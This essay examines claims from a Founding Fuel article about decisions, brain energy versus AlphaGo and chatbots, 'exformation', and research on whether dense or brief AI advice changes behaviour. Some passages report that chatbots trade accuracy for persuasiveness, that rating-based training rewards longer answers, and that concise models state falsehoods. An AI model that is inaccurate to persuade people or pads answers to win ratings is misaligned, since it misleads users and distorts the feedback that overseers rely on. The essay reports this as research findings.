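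The figure of 35,000 decisions a day is even weaker. It comes to one every 1.6 seconds over sixteen waking hours. Popular articles often credit it to *Bad Moves* (2013), a book by the neuroscientist Barbara Sahakian and Jamie Nicole LaBuzetta, rather than to a study that counted decisions. The figure is too low if every glance counts as a decision, because the eyes move about three times a second, and much too high if a decision means weighing one option against another.

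Founding Fuel also contrasts the brain's 20 watts with up to 200,000 for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That figure is reasonable for an earlier version, which beat the European champion in 2015. DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo describes that version as using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which would draw about 164,000 watts at 100 watts per processor and 250 per graphics chip. The version that played Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips, which DeepMind rated at roughly 10,000 watts in total. Its stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed four chips and about 1,000 watts.

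AlphaGo is also not an LLM. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, the amount a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Training the model takes far more energy, and long tasks use more than a typical request, but a person reading a long answer may well use more energy than the computer that generated it. Energy use doesn't affect whether people follow a machine's advice.

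### Exformation

Dominic's remedy is "exformation", a word he takes from Nørretranders and defines as the mental effort of editing a lot of knowledge down to something "brief, clear and actionable". Nørretranders uses the word mainly for what the editing removes, which is everything a speaker has in mind before speaking but leaves unsaid. His favourite example is an exchange between Victor Hugo and his publisher. Hugo sent a question mark to ask how *Les Misérables* was selling, and the publisher replied with an exclamation mark. The story may well be a legend, but it illustrates the idea, since the two men could understand each other's messages only because both already knew what they were talking about.

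One of the two sentences Dominic quotes from Nørretranders blurs this by describing exformation as a summary, such as the total a shopper pays at the till. Under the usual definition, the total is the information and the discarded prices are the exformation. Dominic also quotes from the book *Ex-formation* by the Japanese designer Kenya Hara, who uses the word differently, to mean making familiar things seem unknown so that people look at them afresh.

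If exformation is just good editing, a chatbot can supply it by writing less, but if it is shared context, a short message works only for someone who has that context. Founding Fuel comes closer to the second meaning and gives Dominic's examples of the Christian cross and Gandhi's charkha, the spinning wheel that stood for Indian self-reliance. Both mean a great deal to people who grew up with them and almost nothing to others. Similarly, a doctor can write "URTI, supportive care" to a colleague but would need to give a patient with a cold a longer explanation.

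### When more information helps

Some of the best evidence for Dominic's conclusion comes from research he doesn't cite in the extract. In *How causal information affects decisions* (2020), Min Zheng, Jessecae Marsh and colleagues asked people questions such as how a student could avoid gaining weight at college, and gave some of them an explanation of the causes involved. On familiar subjects, people given the explanation chose the right answer less often than people given only the question. When the questions were about an invented world of mind-reading aliens, which nobody had experience of, participants used the explanations well. This was also true to some extent for type 2 diabetes, where explanations helped people who did not have the condition but not people who did.

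Samantha Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, then tested how much to explain. People decided best when they saw a simple diagram with only the causes that mattered to their choice, and adding even a little more made their decisions worse. This is close to what Dominic recommends, and it supports his advice better than the 20-watt figure does. But the questions were hypothetical and had a correct answer, so the results show whether people understood the advice, not whether they would act on it. The results also don't support the idea that people ignore additional information, since the participants used it and were misled by it.

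The largest study of persuasion by chatbots seems to support the opposite view. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 LLMs about 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the user's moral values. The most successful instruction was to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible. It moved opinions about 27 per cent more than simply telling the model to be persuasive, but it also made the models less accurate. A conversation persuaded people considerably more than a fixed 200-word message, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

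So people do respond to dense information, at least when they are sitting in front of it. But changing an answer on a 100-point scale has no consequences, and the participants had agreed to spend several minutes in conversation. A shopper at a freezer has made no such agreement, has bought ice cream many times before and must decide whether to buy the pack. Dominic could also say that the facts worked as a shortcut. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that people with little at stake were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. If Hackenburg's participants reacted in that way, they responded more to the number of facts than to their content. That would fit Dominic's theory of the mind but undermine his advice to chatbot makers, because the length of the answer would itself be persuasive.

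A trial of personal advice comes closer to measuring actual behaviour. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had British adults spend twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a chatbot. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent said they had followed its advice. People tend to exaggerate how well they follow advice, and some would have done the same thing anyway. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can influence decisions only once they learn to distil. The finding on well-being is more favourable to Dominic's view, since those who received advice ended up no happier than a comparison group who had talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

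The weather forecasts that Dominic welcomed in January 2025 are another useful case, since a farmer decides what to plant only once or twice a year and has a lot to lose. For *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Fiona Burlig and colleagues (2024) gave farmers in the Indian state of Telangana a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Those who learned that it would come later than they had expected cut the area they planted by about a fifth. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts made with AI to about 38 million farmers by text message, which is the kind of distilled communication Dominic recommends. But the farmers in Telangana responded because they had learned something new in time to act on it.

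### Whether chatbots can be brief

Dominic writes that LLMs and chatbots "don't engage in exformation", and complains that a question about treating a cold may produce something like a PhD thesis. This was already an outdated description of what chatbots can do when the book appeared. A user who asks for one sentence about a cold gets one, and condensing long documents is among the most common uses of LLMs. Since August 2025, OpenAI has also offered developers a setting for the length of its models' answers.

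He has a better case about what chatbots do when nobody asks them to be brief. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the improvement in those ratings came from longer answers. If this is still part of the cause, the thesis about the common cold partly reflects what people prefer. When they compare two answers at leisure, they tend to choose the fuller one, even if they would never read it while they had a cold.

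Short answers also have drawbacks that Dominic does not mention. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that instructions to be concise made several models more likely to state falsehoods, partly because correcting a user's mistaken assumption takes space. Newer models may do better, but any short answer makes the reader depend on someone else's choice of what to leave out. For example, "Rest and take paracetamol" is good advice for a cold, but it omits the fact that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, so someone who takes both can exceed the safe dose.
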